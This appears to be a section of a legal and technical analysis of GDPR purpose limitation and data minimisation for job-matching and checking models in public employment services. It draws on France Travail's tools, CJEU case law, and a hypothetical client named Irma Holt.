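Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research, statistics or archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89(1). These include data minimisation, with pseudonymisation where it does not defeat the purpose. The controller must use data that no longer identify anyone if the work can be done with such data.

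Training a matching model does not fit Recital 162's description of statistical purposes. Under that description, the result must be aggregate data, and neither the result nor the underlying personal data may support measures or decisions about any particular person. The model's weights are a kind of aggregate, since training computes them from hundreds of thousands of records, but they are used only to score particular people.

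A service could plausibly argue that a list of suggested vacancies is neither a measure nor a decision if Irma can freely ignore it. The argument is much weaker when an adviser uses the list to agree a plan with her. The recital also contains a tension, because it allows statistical results to be used for other purposes. Suppose Veldania publishes a finding that 38% of warehouse workers who took a stock-control course found work within six months, compared with 27% of those who did not. It would be absurd to forbid Irma's adviser to mention this. A reasonable line would separate a published finding that anyone can take into account from a set of weights that a computer applies to Irma's record.

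The French labour ministry's statistics directorate, Dares, is an example of what the exemption is for. According to its processing register (Dares, 2025), it keeps data on job seekers for eight years for studies and research, for instance on how people return to work. The purpose is to evaluate policies, not to act on the individuals in the files. The data include names and social security numbers, so they are not anonymous, but they stay within the directorate, and outside researchers need authorisation through the committee on statistical confidentiality.

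The research exemption is broader than the one for statistics. Recital 159 covers technological development and privately funded work, and it does not prohibit supporting decisions about individuals. A study that builds and compares several matching models could therefore qualify. Once the service puts the best model into daily use, the purpose is no longer research, and the service must justify that use and any retraining for it in another way. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would state that the exemption applies regardless of the five factors. It would also define scientific research broadly enough to include work that serves a commercial interest, but the routine operation of a matching system would still not count as research.

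### France Travail's checking tools

France Travail has built tools that use job-seeker records to check the job seekers, which is a difficult case for purpose limitation. On 20 July 2026, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Radio France's investigative unit revealed an internal document about an algorithm for selecting people whose job searches should be checked. France Travail had presented the document to its AI ethics committee. The document is dated 10 December 2025 (Jonniaux, 2026, *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*).

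France Travail trained the model on about 60,000 past checks, each of which its staff had labelled "suspect" or "not suspect". The model reads 26 variables from a person's file and sorts the file into one of the same two categories. 01net's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler* (2026) lists some of them:

- declared activities and recent interviews
- visibility to recruiters
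- education and time since registration
- which of France Travail's services the person uses, and how much
- past failures to meet obligations

Other variables include whether the person has put a CV online and whether they have cancelled or postponed appointments.

Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the test covered some 7,000 files of people who had left their jobs by mutual agreement with their employer. France Travail wants to extend the model to other groups and send its checking teams a targeted list every month. The model affects who is at risk of a sanction, although it does not impose sanctions itself.

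The second tool became public on 23 October 2026, when La Quadrature du Net published another internal document, presented to the ethics committee on 30 June. *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) describes a generative AI system, similar to ChatGPT, that reads the file of someone France Travail has already selected for a check. The system writes a summary with "points of attention" to prepare the conclusions, and staff decide on any sanction. According to the document, the system will use data available to the checking teams. La Quadrature infers that this data includes the person's whole file, the assessment of their situation and their exchanges with the checkers.

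France Travail expects the time saved to help the same number of staff carry out 1.5 million checks in 2027, about 400,000 more than in 2026. By 2030 it aims to make checks systematic by automating the whole process, from selecting people to checking them. La Quadrature argues that this would be technically easy, because France Travail would give the system access to everyone's data and change its prompt, the written instructions it follows. The group acknowledges that the system might also need software tools for tasks such as sending emails. It bases its account of the first stage on a published document, but its description of how the later system would work is partly a forecast.

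France Travail argues that the selection model removes preconceptions by proposing files based on objective criteria. This is a fair point against selection by hunch, but it depends on the training labels. If staff chose many of the 60,000 people because they already seemed suspicious, the model was trained on a skewed group. La Quadrature complains that France Travail refuses to release the source code, so outsiders cannot check for bias.

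France Travail told the news site Mediapart that tools like the generative one would improve the quality of support in finding work, by ensuring that any sanction still rests on an adviser's examination of the individual case (quoted in Bernard, 2026, *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs*). This is a real example of the third premise above, since the agency describes a tool for checking people as an improvement to the help they receive.

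The press coverage of the two tools reports no finding by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, warned in January 2026 that France Travail's use of AI carried high risks for personal data, transparency and bias, according to 24matins' *France Travail et l’IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026).

### Whether support data may feed checks

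France Travail has kept support and checks organisationally separate since 2015, when its predecessor set up a specialised checking team. The government described this arrangement in a written answer of June 2026, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Prévenir les abus des ruptures conventionnelles*. The agency selects people for checks at random, by national targeting criteria, or on a report from the adviser who supports them. Information from support could therefore lead to a check long before the new model, but only if an adviser decided to report someone, whereas the model could draw on support data about everyone each month.

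According to the same answer, of every 100 people checked in 2025, 63 were looking for work, pursuing a career plan or had an excuse, 22 were discouraged and got help to restart their search, and 15 received a sanction or lost their registration. Of the 944,000 checks, roughly 140,000 therefore led to a sanction or loss of registration, and 800,000 led to neither. A selection model could spare many of those 800,000 people a check, which is the best argument for using one. However, France Travail plans to carry out more checks, so better targeting would not necessarily reduce the number of blameless people checked.

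Without a statute, this reuse would probably fail the compatibility test. Suppose Irma tells her adviser that she cancelled two appointments because her back hurt, and Veldania's service then treats the cancellations as grounds for suspicion. The purposes are somewhat linked, since benefit usually depends on looking for work and claimants know this. But Irma spoke to the adviser to get help, the information concerns her health, and she could lose her income. Pseudonymisation is a weak safeguard here, because the service has to re-identify her to check her. If clients learn that anything they tell an adviser may count against them, some will say less, and the service will have poorer data for finding them work.

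By contrast, a service collects records of earlier checks in order to check people, so training a selection model on them is close to the original purpose. The French model uses both kinds of data. Its labels come from checks, while variables such as the use of services come at least partly from support records.

A statute can change the result in two ways. The first is to name checking as a purpose from the start, so that it is not a new purpose and the compatibility test does not apply. France did this in an older version of Article R. 5312-38 of the Labour Code, translated by French Business Law, which authorised a single information system for job seekers and listed control of their job search among its purposes, alongside support and fraud prevention. A model agreement issued by the Ministère du Travail (2025) likewise covers the sharing of information about support, checks and sanctions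 between France Travail and its partners. This makes it difficult to argue that France Travail may never use the file for checks. It is less clear that a general reference to control covers training a predictive model on tens of thousands of other people's files, and the Norwegian regulator was concerned about the same gap.

A statute can also authorise a new purpose, even an incompatible one, for data the service already holds. Article 23(1) lists social security among the interests that can justify such a law, but a court can examine whether the law goes further than necessary.

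Whether placement records may be reused can depend on the wording of a statute, as in Wallonia. Employers there who use FOREM's services must report back on the candidates it sends them. A 2021 decree allows FOREM to use these reports to improve its support and its answers to employers' needs, but not to check whether job seekers are available for work. A draft decree would repeal this text, and FOREM would then use the reports for these checks as well. The Autorité de protection des données objected that the draft no longer defined what employers had to report, which was more serious now that sanctions could follow. It did not say that a legislature could never allow the reports to be used for checks. It wanted the decree to limit the reports to whether the candidate was invited to an interview, came and was hired, plus general and verifiable reasons for a rejection. It also said that employers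 should not assess anyone's personality.

The regulator also insisted that the decree itself specify which data FOREM may use for each purpose, including assessing how employable someone is, because not everything in the single file is necessary for every purpose. This is stricter than the Austrian ruling on AMAS, mainly because Belgium's constitution requires the legislature to settle the essential elements of data processing. A service elsewhere therefore cannot assume that its own courts would require as much. The requirement is still a sensible model for drafting, because a law that permits data use for "support and control" does not establish that a checker needs to read about Irma's prayers.

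### Purpose limits for trained models

These rules apply only to personal data, so if a trained model contains none, the GDPR does not directly restrict what its owner does with the weights. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier proposed closing this gap by law. The controller would have to set a purpose for a model before training it, and could train, use or pass on the model only for purposes consistent with those for which it obtained the training data. They argue that a trained model gives its owner power over people who are not in the training data, and that this power can move to another organisation without any transfer of personal data. In one of their examples, medical researchers train a model to detect illness, and an insurer or employer could then use it to screen applicants.

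Job matching offers an example that requires no transfer. Suppose Veldania's model gives Irma high scores for several vacancies, but she is still out of work after nine applications. A checker could take the gap between her scores and her results as evidence that she is not making a real effort to find work. The service would only have to run its existing model for a different purpose, without training anything or collecting new data.

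The GDPR already covers part of this case, because the service must justify its purpose in applying the model to Irma's record, but this protects only her record. Pavel's record helped to build the model, and if the weights no longer count as his personal data, he has no say in whether the service uses a job-matching model to find suspects. Critics of the proposal could say that protecting Irma's record is enough, because a model harms nobody until somebody applies it. Pavel may still reasonably object to the new use, even though it does not affect him personally.

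General-purpose models raise a more difficult objection. The language model in a system like France Travail's generative tool can summarise a file, draft a letter or choose whom to check, depending on its prompt. A purpose limit attached to the model's weights would either be too broad to exclude anything or forbid most of the model's intended uses. For these models, it makes more sense to attach the limit to the whole application, including the prompt, the data it can read and the actions it can take.

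The limit could also prevent valuable reuse. Biega and Finck mention that speech recordings from voice-operated devices can train models to predict a speaker's health. Such predictions might help patients or harm job applicants. A compatibility test for models, similar to the one for data, would be more flexible than a strict ban. Enforcement would remain difficult, because model weights are easy to copy and an outsider can rarely tell what an organisation uses them for.

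The proposal is not law, but a service that uses a specialised matching model can adopt the limit voluntarily with little difficulty. This would strengthen its case under the fourth and fifth factors, because the limit rules out the worst consequences in advance.

### Building purposes into the system

A service that wants to use data only for its stated purposes should start by separating its data stores. Veldania's service could keep one for placement, one for benefits and checks, and one for training copies, each with its own keys and administrators. Separate teams are not enough if they all query the same database. When checkers need a fact from the placement store, such as whether Irma attended a compulsory appointment, the system can send them that one answer instead of giving them access to her file.

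Each dataset and model then needs a label that software can read. It should state the permitted purposes, the legal basis, the origin of the data and the deletion date. Combining datasets is where labels are most useful. If P(D) is the set of purposes permitted for dataset D, a cautious rule for a model M trained on several datasets is:

P(M) ⊆ P(D₁) ∩ P(D₂) ∩ … ∩ P(Dₙ)

A model may serve only purposes that all of its training datasets permit. Suppose the placement histories permit {placement, matching-model training} and the records of past checks permit {checks, selection-model training}. The two sets don't overlap, so the system would block training any model on both. Someone would first have to add a purpose to one of the labels, which would require a statute or a documented compatibility test. The GDPR does not prescribe this rule, but the rule has the advantage that a named person has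 to decide whether to mix support data with check data.

Finally, the system should check the purpose of each request as well as the identity of the person making it. In Veldania the results might look like this:

| Request | Stated purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser opens Irma's record | Placement | Allow |
| Training program reads 400,000 pseudonymised histories | Matching-model training | Allow until the deletion date |
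| Statistician calculates placement rates by occupation | Statistics | Allow; release aggregates only |
| Checker asks whether Irma attended a compulsory appointment | Checks | Allow if the statute covers this item |
| Checker runs the matching model on Irma's record | Checks | Refuse |

Staff can state a false purpose, so the service also has to log requests and compare them with the work staff actually do. A checker who opens forty records for "placement" in one afternoon should have to explain why. The matching model's scores need labels too, because a checker who cannot run the model could otherwise read them in a spreadsheet.

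If the service uses a generative tool, it should treat the prompt and the list of permitted actions as part of the labelled system and keep each version for audit. Changing a single sentence in the prompt may turn an instruction to summarise one selected person's file into an instruction to search all files for people worth checking. That search serves a new purpose and should go through a new assessment before anyone can run it.

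## Data minimisation in training: how many records and which fields

Data minimisation, the rule that data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, governs how many of the 400,000 placement histories Veldania's training program should read, and which fields. A purpose label can allow the program to read the histories, but it does not set these limits.

### Adequate, relevant and necessary

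Data are relevant if they bear on the purpose. Biega and Finck give the example of an online shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products. The date would be relevant only if the recommendations were based on astrology. Irma's forklift licence is relevant to matching her with vacancies, but the amount of her benefit is not.

Data are adequate if they are good enough for the purpose, which can require a service to use more data. If Veldania's training data include very few people who went back to work after a long illness, the model may rank vacancies badly for such people, and the service may then need more of their records.

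The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary, meaning the minimum that achieves the controller's purpose. Data are probably not necessary if the controller could get the same result with less of them, or with anonymous data. This wording is somewhat stricter than that of the preceding directive, which only prohibited "excessive" data. Biega and Finck argue that the requirement also covers the kind of data, so a controller should use as little sensitive data as possible and pseudonymise the rest where it can.

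All three requirements depend on how the controller words the purpose. Suppose Veldania's service is choosing between these versions:

- "To recommend vacancies." A program that compares skills and wishes with fixed weights can do this, so no past records are necessary.
- "To list the job a person eventually takes among the top 20 vacancies in at least 78% of cases." The service may use as many records as it takes to reach 78%.
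- "To recommend vacancies as accurately as possible." Any record that improves the model, however slightly, now looks necessary.

An auditor can check only the version with a figure. Biega and Finck likewise suggest tying the purpose to measured performance. The controller still has to choose the measure and decide whether the average user or every user should benefit.

A service could also set its target so high that it needs every record it has. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) make this harder to defend.

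### Mousse and Schrems v Meta

SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to identify themselves as "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that fights discrimination based on sex, gender and sexual orientation, complained to the CNIL, which found no breach of the GDPR. The case went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred it to the Court of Justice (C-394/23).

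On 9 January 2025 the Court held that collecting customers' titles was not "objectively indispensable", in particular where the purpose was to personalise commercial communication, according to its press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). The company could use a greeting that suits everyone, as European Interest's *European Court rules asking train customers to reveal their gender identity* explains. Titles helped the company personalise its messages, but they were unnecessary because it could communicate with its customers without them.

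The Conseil d'État later applied this ruling against SNCF Connect. Particle News' *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms* reports that some gender data may be justified for services such as women-only sleeping compartments, but that this does not justify requiring it for every booking. Similarly, Irma's 10 kg lifting limit matters for warehouse jobs, but that is not a reason to ask every job seeker about their health.

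"Objectively indispensable" is the test for whether processing is necessary for a contract, but a public employment service usually relies on its public task. However, Practical Law's *CJEU finds customer's title is not necessary data* (2025) notes that the judgment also concerned data minimisation. That principle applies whatever the legal basis.

*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) concerned the amount of data. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that he saw adverts aimed at gay people although he had never shared information about his sexuality on Facebook, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*. An Austrian court asked whether a platform may aggregate and analyse, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it holds, without limits on time or type of data. The Court of Justice ruled on 4 October 2024 that it may not, according to its press release,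 *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024).

The barristers' chambers 5 Essex, in *The Data Brief*, read the judgment as a matter of proportionality, because using all the data, however sensitive, interfered too much with users' rights. This matters for training because more data may well improve targeted advertising, and if improvement alone made data necessary, Meta could have justified keeping almost anything. The Court did not set a number of years or list the permitted types of data, and helping people find work is a better reason for using personal data than selling advertising. But an employment service that trains its model on every field from every year would have much the same problem as Meta.

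### People, fields, detail and years

A service can reduce its training data in four ways:

| What the service cuts | Example from Veldania |
|---|---|
| People | Train on 40,000 randomly chosen placements instead of 400,000 |
| Fields | Leave out sex and country of birth |
| Detail within a field | Replace "3 May 1974" with "aged 50 to 54", and the home address with a district |
| Years of history | Use only placements since 2022 |

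Leaving Pavel Dorn out of the sample protects him completely, at least as far as the training copy is concerned, while removing only his sex protects him very little if the copy still contains his whole career.

A service should limit both how old the placements in its training data are and how far back each person's work history goes. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) draws on German administrative records covering 1975 to 2017. To predict long-term unemployment, it uses only unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015, which still leaves 553,980 spells from 274,515 job seekers. Limiting the spell dates doesn't by itself limit the work histories, because a spell that began in 2010 can come with a history that began in 1985.

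Veldania's service should check whether old placements help by training on earlier years and testing on the most recent one, because the model will be ranking current vacancies. Testing on placements drawn at random from all ten years would overstate how useful old records are. How long the service may keep the records is a separate question.

### Recommendations from less data per person

Recommender systems often need much less data about each user than their operators hold. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tested this on film ratings from about 2,500 people, each of whom had rated at least 45 films. They gave the system all the ratings from 70% of the users. For each of the other users, they gave it between one and 100 ratings and had it predict ratings they had withheld.

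Matrix factorisation, a common method, had a typical error of 0.818 on a scale from 0.5 to 5 when it used all the available data. The error rose to 0.828 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, which left out 79% of the available data on these users, and to 0.876 with a single rating. A method that looks for similar users lost more accuracy, with its error rising from 0.915 to 0.963 at 15 ratings.

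The numbers slightly overstate the system's performance, because most people give films middling ratings, which are easy to predict. Some individuals also had substantial losses that the averages don't show. The system had already learned from the complete data of the other 70%. The experiment therefore suggests that the service may not need all 63 of Irma's clicks to make her recommendations, but it does not establish how many former clients' records the service needs for training.

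In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest part of each user's history that would preserve a set share of recommendation quality. They used two models, EASE and ItemKNN, and three public datasets of films and songs.

| Quality to preserve | History kept with EASE | History kept with ItemKNN |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49–67% | 16–49% |
| 100% | 98–99% | 88–almost 100% |

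(The ranges cover the three datasets, using the best reduction method for each.) Nearly all of a person's history is therefore necessary if the controller accepts no loss, but half of it can become unnecessary at a 2% loss. The GDPR does not specify how much loss a controller should accept, and Leysen and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of necessity would be difficult to implement.

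Biega and Finck worry that a controller might choose an algorithm that needs a lot of data to justify collecting more. But a model that needs less data can also give worse recommendations. On the Netflix film data, EASE scored 0.375 with the shortened histories, while ItemKNN scored only 0.324 with the full ones. A service should therefore compare models by the quality they reach with a given amount of data, rather than by how much data each can do without.

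This method is also limited in practice because it can identify clicks to delete only after the service has collected them. It starts with a person's full history and removes one item at a time.

### How many people: the learning curve

The British and Norwegian data protection authorities suggest using learning curves to decide how much training data is enough. A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of records used to train it. The error usually falls quickly at first and then levels off.

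Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, turned this into a stopping rule:

1. Collect a batch of data.
2. Train the model on samples of increasing size and measure each version's error on separate test data.
3. Fit a curve to the results.
4. Stop if the curve's slope has fallen below a threshold. Otherwise, collect another batch.

The formula for the learning curve strongly affected how much data was collected. The team used three pieces, each of the form error = a × n^(−b), because the early, middle and late parts of a learning curve fall at different rates. In one test with 1,500 people's reviews of businesses, this rule stopped after collecting 41% of the available data, close to the 42% for a benchmark with access to all the measurements. With the usual single curve, which overestimated the value of more data, collection continued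 to 62%. A controller using the single curve could sincerely believe that it needed about 50% more data than it did.

Now take an invented learning curve for Veldania. Error is the share of test cases in which the job a person took is missing from the model's top 20, and n is the number of placement records:

error(n) = 0.20 + 2/√n

| Records | Error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.220 |
| 40,000 | 0.210 |
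| 400,000 | 0.203 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.202 |

Increasing the training data from 40,000 records to one million reduces the error by 0.8 percentage points and requires data on 25 times as many people. The service has only 400,000 placements from the past ten years, so it would also have to use records from well before 2016.

If 50,000 people use the lists each year, the additional 960,000 records would put the right job in the top 20 for about 400 more of them. The benefit is real but modest, because people whose job falls outside the top 20 can scroll down or search for themselves. Showing 25 vacancies instead of 20 may be a less intrusive way to achieve it. If that helped as many people, the additional records would be hard to call necessary after *Mousse*.

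On this curve, the number of records needed also depends heavily on the accuracy target in the stated purpose. A target of 78% requires 10,000 records, 79% requires 40,000, and 79.8% requires one million. No number of records would achieve 80%, because the error stays above 0.20. To reach 80%, the service would need different fields or a better model.

A stopping rule avoids choosing a target that happens to require every record. Suppose the service stops adding records when another 10,000 would reduce the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. The slope of this curve is −1/n^1.5, so the service would stop at about 46,000 records. With a threshold of 0.01 points, it would stop at about 215,000. The service has to choose and justify the threshold, preferably before seeing the curve.

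The invented formula probably favours large datasets too much. In the test with business reviews, a curve of the same general type, with a fixed minimum error, stopped at 53% rather than 42%.

The best argument for a larger sample is that a small one may include too few people in rare occupations. If one placement in 1,000 is for a sign-language interpreter, a random sample of 40,000 contains only about 40 interpreters, which may be too few. The service can fix this without using a million records by including every interpreter it has placed and only a sample of the warehouse workers.

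### Which fields: removing one at a time

To test fields, the service can train the model with all of them, remove one, retrain and measure the error again. These results are invented, and use 40,000 records:

| Field removed | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | |
| Work history | 29.4% | Keep |
| Skills and qualifications | 27.1% | Keep |
| Job wishes | 25.8% | Keep |
| Address | 22.9% | Keep the district only |
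| Activity log | 21.9% | Keep applications, drop clicks |
| Health limitations | 21.6% | Drop from training |
| Date of birth | 21.2% | Drop |
| Country of birth | 21.1% | Drop |
| Sex | 21.0% | Drop |
| Benefits | 21.0% | Drop |
| Adviser's note | 20.8% | Drop |

The decisions depend on more than the size of the error. Training on health limitations helps a little, but the service can get much of the benefit by filtering out unsuitable jobs when it makes a list for someone who has told it about a limitation, so it doesn't need to train on thousands of other people's health data. It should also test reduced versions of the address and the activity log. If the error is 21.1% with the district alone, the street and house number are unnecessary.

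Small differences in error rate may be due to chance. With 10,000 test cases, an error rate of about 21% has a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. The service should therefore repeat the training on several samples before concluding that the adviser's note makes the model worse. Whether to keep sex or country of birth outside the model to test for discrimination is a separate question.

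Removing one field at a time can also mislead, because two overlapping fields can each look dispensable even though removing both would greatly increase the model's error. For example, date of birth may look useless because the length of a work history roughly indicates age. The only complete solution is to test every combination, and p fields have 2^p combinations, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out. Testing all 2,048 combinations of the eleven fields in the table is feasible with a small model, but testing every combination of the more than 400 characteristics in the Flemish profiling tool is impossible. The usual compromise is to drop the least useful field, retrain, and repeat until the error rises too much.

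Research on real job data offers some guidance on which fields matter, though it does not settle the choice for Veldania. *Salience and Market-aware Skill Extraction for Job Targeting* (2020) describes a LinkedIn model that identifies the most important skills for a vacancy. The model beat a baseline by 56.99% on a standard accuracy measure when it used all its features, and by 55.43% when it used only those that describe how prominent a skill is in the job advertisement. Although the paper calls both groups of features crucial, under the GDPR one could ask whether the last 1.56 points justify using features drawn from members' data. However, identifying a vacancy's main skills is easier to do without personal data than ranking vacancies for Irma.

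The French experiments indicate which kinds of data are valuable, although they compared whole algorithms rather than single fields. Bied and colleagues argue that the best ranking depends on how much a person would value a job and how likely an application is to succeed. By that standard, data on application behaviour brought the largest gain. Combining it with information on preferences and hiring chances improved the result further, but by less. A service that already trains on applications would have to justify adding hiring records with that smaller gain.

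A profiling model can work with a short list of fields. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) uses 17 inputs from Swiss records to predict long-term unemployment. Several inputs overlap, such as the three that describe city size, so the 17 amount to about nine facts about a person and their region. The predictions were right about 64% of the time. Without a comparison with a model that uses more fields, this result does not show that nine facts are enough.

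An outside auditor would find this harder to check, because it is usually unclear which inputs a trained model needs. A model may also use an unimportant field as a shortcut. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) proposes editing a trained model to switch off as many inputs as possible. An auditor could then verify from the model's structure that it no longer uses a field. But the service would already have used the field in training, so this method doesn't replace testing fields beforehand.

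### Less data can carry the same risk

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat minimisation as an optimisation problem. They imagine the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each field, and allow the controller to delete any single entry. The aim is to:

minimise the number of entries kept, subject to L(reduced) − L(full) ≤ α

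L(reduced) and L(full) are the errors, measured on the original data, of models trained on the reduced table and the full table. α is the largest acceptable loss. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so the team tested several approximate methods.

On a dataset of 11,162 bank customers, the best method kept 18.75% of the entries and lost 2% in accuracy. With 6.25% of the entries, it lost 5%. Across five runs of one method, each keeping a quarter of the entries, no two runs had more than 25.51% of their kept entries in common. Many different small datasets can therefore serve the same purpose. A regulator cannot reasonably demand that a controller find a single minimum dataset, but can ask why the controller chose one that includes sensitive entries.

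Smaller datasets were not always safer. With most methods, an attacker could still match nearly every record in a dataset of handwritten digits to its original after about 80% of the data had been removed. Removing whole fields worked badly on both datasets, because the remaining fields were often enough to single out a record. An attacker could also estimate some missing values from the remaining ones. Removing whole records at random reduced the risk of identification much more reliably, because the people in those records were no longer in the data.

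This was a severe test, because the simulated attacker already had the complete original records and only had to match them. A thief with Veldania's training copy would normally know much less. But a former colleague of Irma's would know that she spent 11 years in a warehouse, four of them as a shift supervisor, and has a forklift licence. In a small district, that may be enough to find her record and read the rest of it, even with her name, sex and date of birth removed.

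Ganesh and colleagues also made a simple change to their methods so that they were more likely to delete fields with many different values, which identify people most easily. On the digits, this cut the risk of identification by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of software that detects unusual events in video, similarly measures both privacy leakage and performance at each level of data reduction. The controller can then discard any version that leaks more and performs worse than another. Veldania's service could do the same when it tests fields, by recording how many people have a unique combination of values in each version. Replacing exact employment dates with years might make far fewer people unique while barely affecting the error.

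### Whether usefulness can be known in advance

Developers often object that they cannot know which data are useful until they have trained the model. Machine learning is valuable because it finds unexpected patterns, so requiring developers to justify each field beforehand seems to exclude the best discoveries. Biega and Finck partly agree. To decide whether to leave out data, developers must predict how that would affect performance, but the prediction may be wrong, and computer science has no ready-made method for making it.

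But the objection does not justify collecting everything. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a general account of the law, explains that data minimisation prohibits gathering as much personal data as possible just because it could be useful in the future. A service can find out what it needs by running a pilot on a small sample, measuring what each field and each additional batch contributes, and expanding only where the results justify it. Shanmugam and colleagues' rule works this way, starting from 10% of the data.

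Veldania's service could begin with 10,000 recent placements and the fields that are obviously relevant: work history, skills and job wishes. It could then double the sample until the stopping rule applies, and test doubtful fields one by one on the sample it already has. If it does not yet record clicks in detail, it could log those of 2,000 volunteers for three months. If the clicks do not improve the ranking, it would delete the log and never collect clicks from the other job seekers.

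Pilots have drawbacks. A pilot also needs a legal basis, and it will use some data that turn out to be unnecessary. Volunteers may differ from other clients. Results from small samples are noisier, as Shanmugam and colleagues found, and a large model may need far more than 10,000 examples to learn to use a field. If the service has a specific reason to expect this, it can justify a larger pilot with a fixed size and an end date. A general hope that the data will prove useful is not enough, because it would justify a pilot of any size, including one with all 400,000 records.

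## Data minimisation when a language model is in use

Veldania's service decides which records and fields to train on each time it trains the model. When the model is in use, the service has to decide what data to enter for every request, because each request includes somebody's data. The matching model described so far accepts only a fixed list of fields, but a large language model accepts any text. An adviser can paste in Irma Holt's whole record or type a remark about her back, and the model will process it.

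Many services also connect the language model to their files so that it can answer questions about a particular client. Software then copies the client's data into the model's input with the adviser's prompt. It is easiest to program the software to copy the whole record every time, even if the adviser only wants to find a forklift course. The GDPR applies to this copying even if the model stores nothing. Unnecessary details can also change the answer. A model that receives Irma's health history might suggest only undemanding courses, although her back problem doesn't affect whether she can learn bookkeeping.

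### The CNIL and Conseils Personnalisés

The CNIL worked through this problem with France Travail on a tool called Conseils Personnalisés ("personalised advice"). It chose the project for its regulatory sandbox from more than twenty applications, most of them for generative AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and public services "sandbox"* (CNIL, 2023). The two teams met monthly from January to June 2024, and the CNIL announced the results on 18 April 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and public services* (2025).

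The tool helps an adviser choose courses and events for a job seeker, such as a public speaking course or a local job fair. The CNIL's *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025) describes three inputs: a catalogue of more than 20,000 courses from France Travail and its partners, the job seeker's France Travail profile, and the adviser's prompt. After comparing several language models, France Travail chose Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, and planned to run it on its own machines.

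The design is known as retrieval-augmented generation. A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. Software computes an embedding for every course in the catalogue and stores it.
2. The adviser writes a prompt about what the client needs.
3. The software computes an embedding for the request and finds the courses with the most similar ones.
4. It puts the descriptions of those courses, the client's profile and the prompt into the model's input.
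5. The model writes a recommendation from that input.

Retrieval helps with data protection because the service can keep clients' files in a database instead of training the model on them. If Irma corrects an entry, the next answer uses the corrected version. The fourth step is also a convenient place to limit the data, since the service's own software selects what to copy.

To set that limit, the two teams checked where each item in the job seeker's file came from and whether the tool needed it. They found that some items were useless for recommending courses and could lead to biased or discriminatory suggestions. The CNIL did not publish a list of the rejected items, so another service would have to review its own file. The original plan was to rely on professional data such as diplomas and skills, which is a sensible place to start.

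### Controlling what advisers type

A review of the file does not control the prompt, where advisers can write anything they like. The CNIL advised them to avoid details such as a client's family situation or health, and proposed four measures that a service can combine:

| Measure | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Standard prompts leave room for only a few details | Less flexibility, which weakens the case for using generative AI |
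| Blocked words | The software rejects terms for sensitive or very personal matters | Requires automated analysis of the text |
| Alerts | A notification appears when the adviser enters certain words | Same, and the adviser can ignore it |
| Guidance and training | A message in the tool, a charter and lessons in writing prompts | Depends on the adviser |

Guidance and training are the minimum. The regulator accepted that a service cannot keep all personal data out of prompts if the tool is to be flexible.

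The loss of flexibility matters legally as well as practically. If a template has boxes only for occupation, skills and district, an ordinary search form could probably do the same job, which makes it harder to explain why the service needs a language model. Free text is useful for unusual requests, such as finding a course for someone who managed a shop abroad but has no certificates to prove it. A service could offer templates for common requests and keep a free-text box, with alerts, for the rest.

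The CNIL based its advice on a locally installed model. It warned that using a model inside the provider's own network risks a loss of confidentiality. Every request would send a client's details to another company, and the service would depend on its contract with that company to control what happens to them. Local installation means fewer organisations handle the data, but it does not reduce the amount of data the model processes.

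DINUM (2026), the French state's digital directorate, also tells public employees to prioritise their own administration's tools or those shared between ministries. Overly strict filters could undermine this advice, because an adviser whose official tool keeps rejecting prompts may paste the same text into a public chatbot. That would be worse than letting the local model read it.

The CNIL's staff concluded that the tool did not appear to produce decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so Article 22 did not prohibit it.

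### One request for Irma Holt

Suppose Irma wants to move from the warehouse floor to an office job in stock control, and her adviser asks a language model to suggest suitable courses from Veldania's catalogue of 6,000. The first version of the tool sends the model her whole record, including the adviser's note, while the second sends only the data needed to compare courses.

| Field | First version | Reduced version |
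|---|---|---|
| Client number and name | 480217, Irma Holt | Nothing |
| Address | 14 Mill Lane, Orrin | Nothing; a search filter handles distance |
| Date of birth, sex, country of birth | 3 May 1974, female, Morocco | Nothing |
| Work history | 11 years in a warehouse, 4 as shift supervisor | The same |
| Skills and qualifications | Forklift licence, stock-control software | The same |
| Job wishes | Day shifts, 30 hours, 40 minutes' travel | The new goal: office-based stock control |
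| Benefits | Unemployment benefit since February 2026 | Nothing |
| Health limitations | No lifting above 10 kg | Nothing; a search filter handles lifting |
| Activity log | 63 clicks, 9 applications | Nothing |
| Adviser's note | "Back still painful. Wants Fridays free for prayers." | Nothing; the adviser ticks "unavailable on Fridays" |

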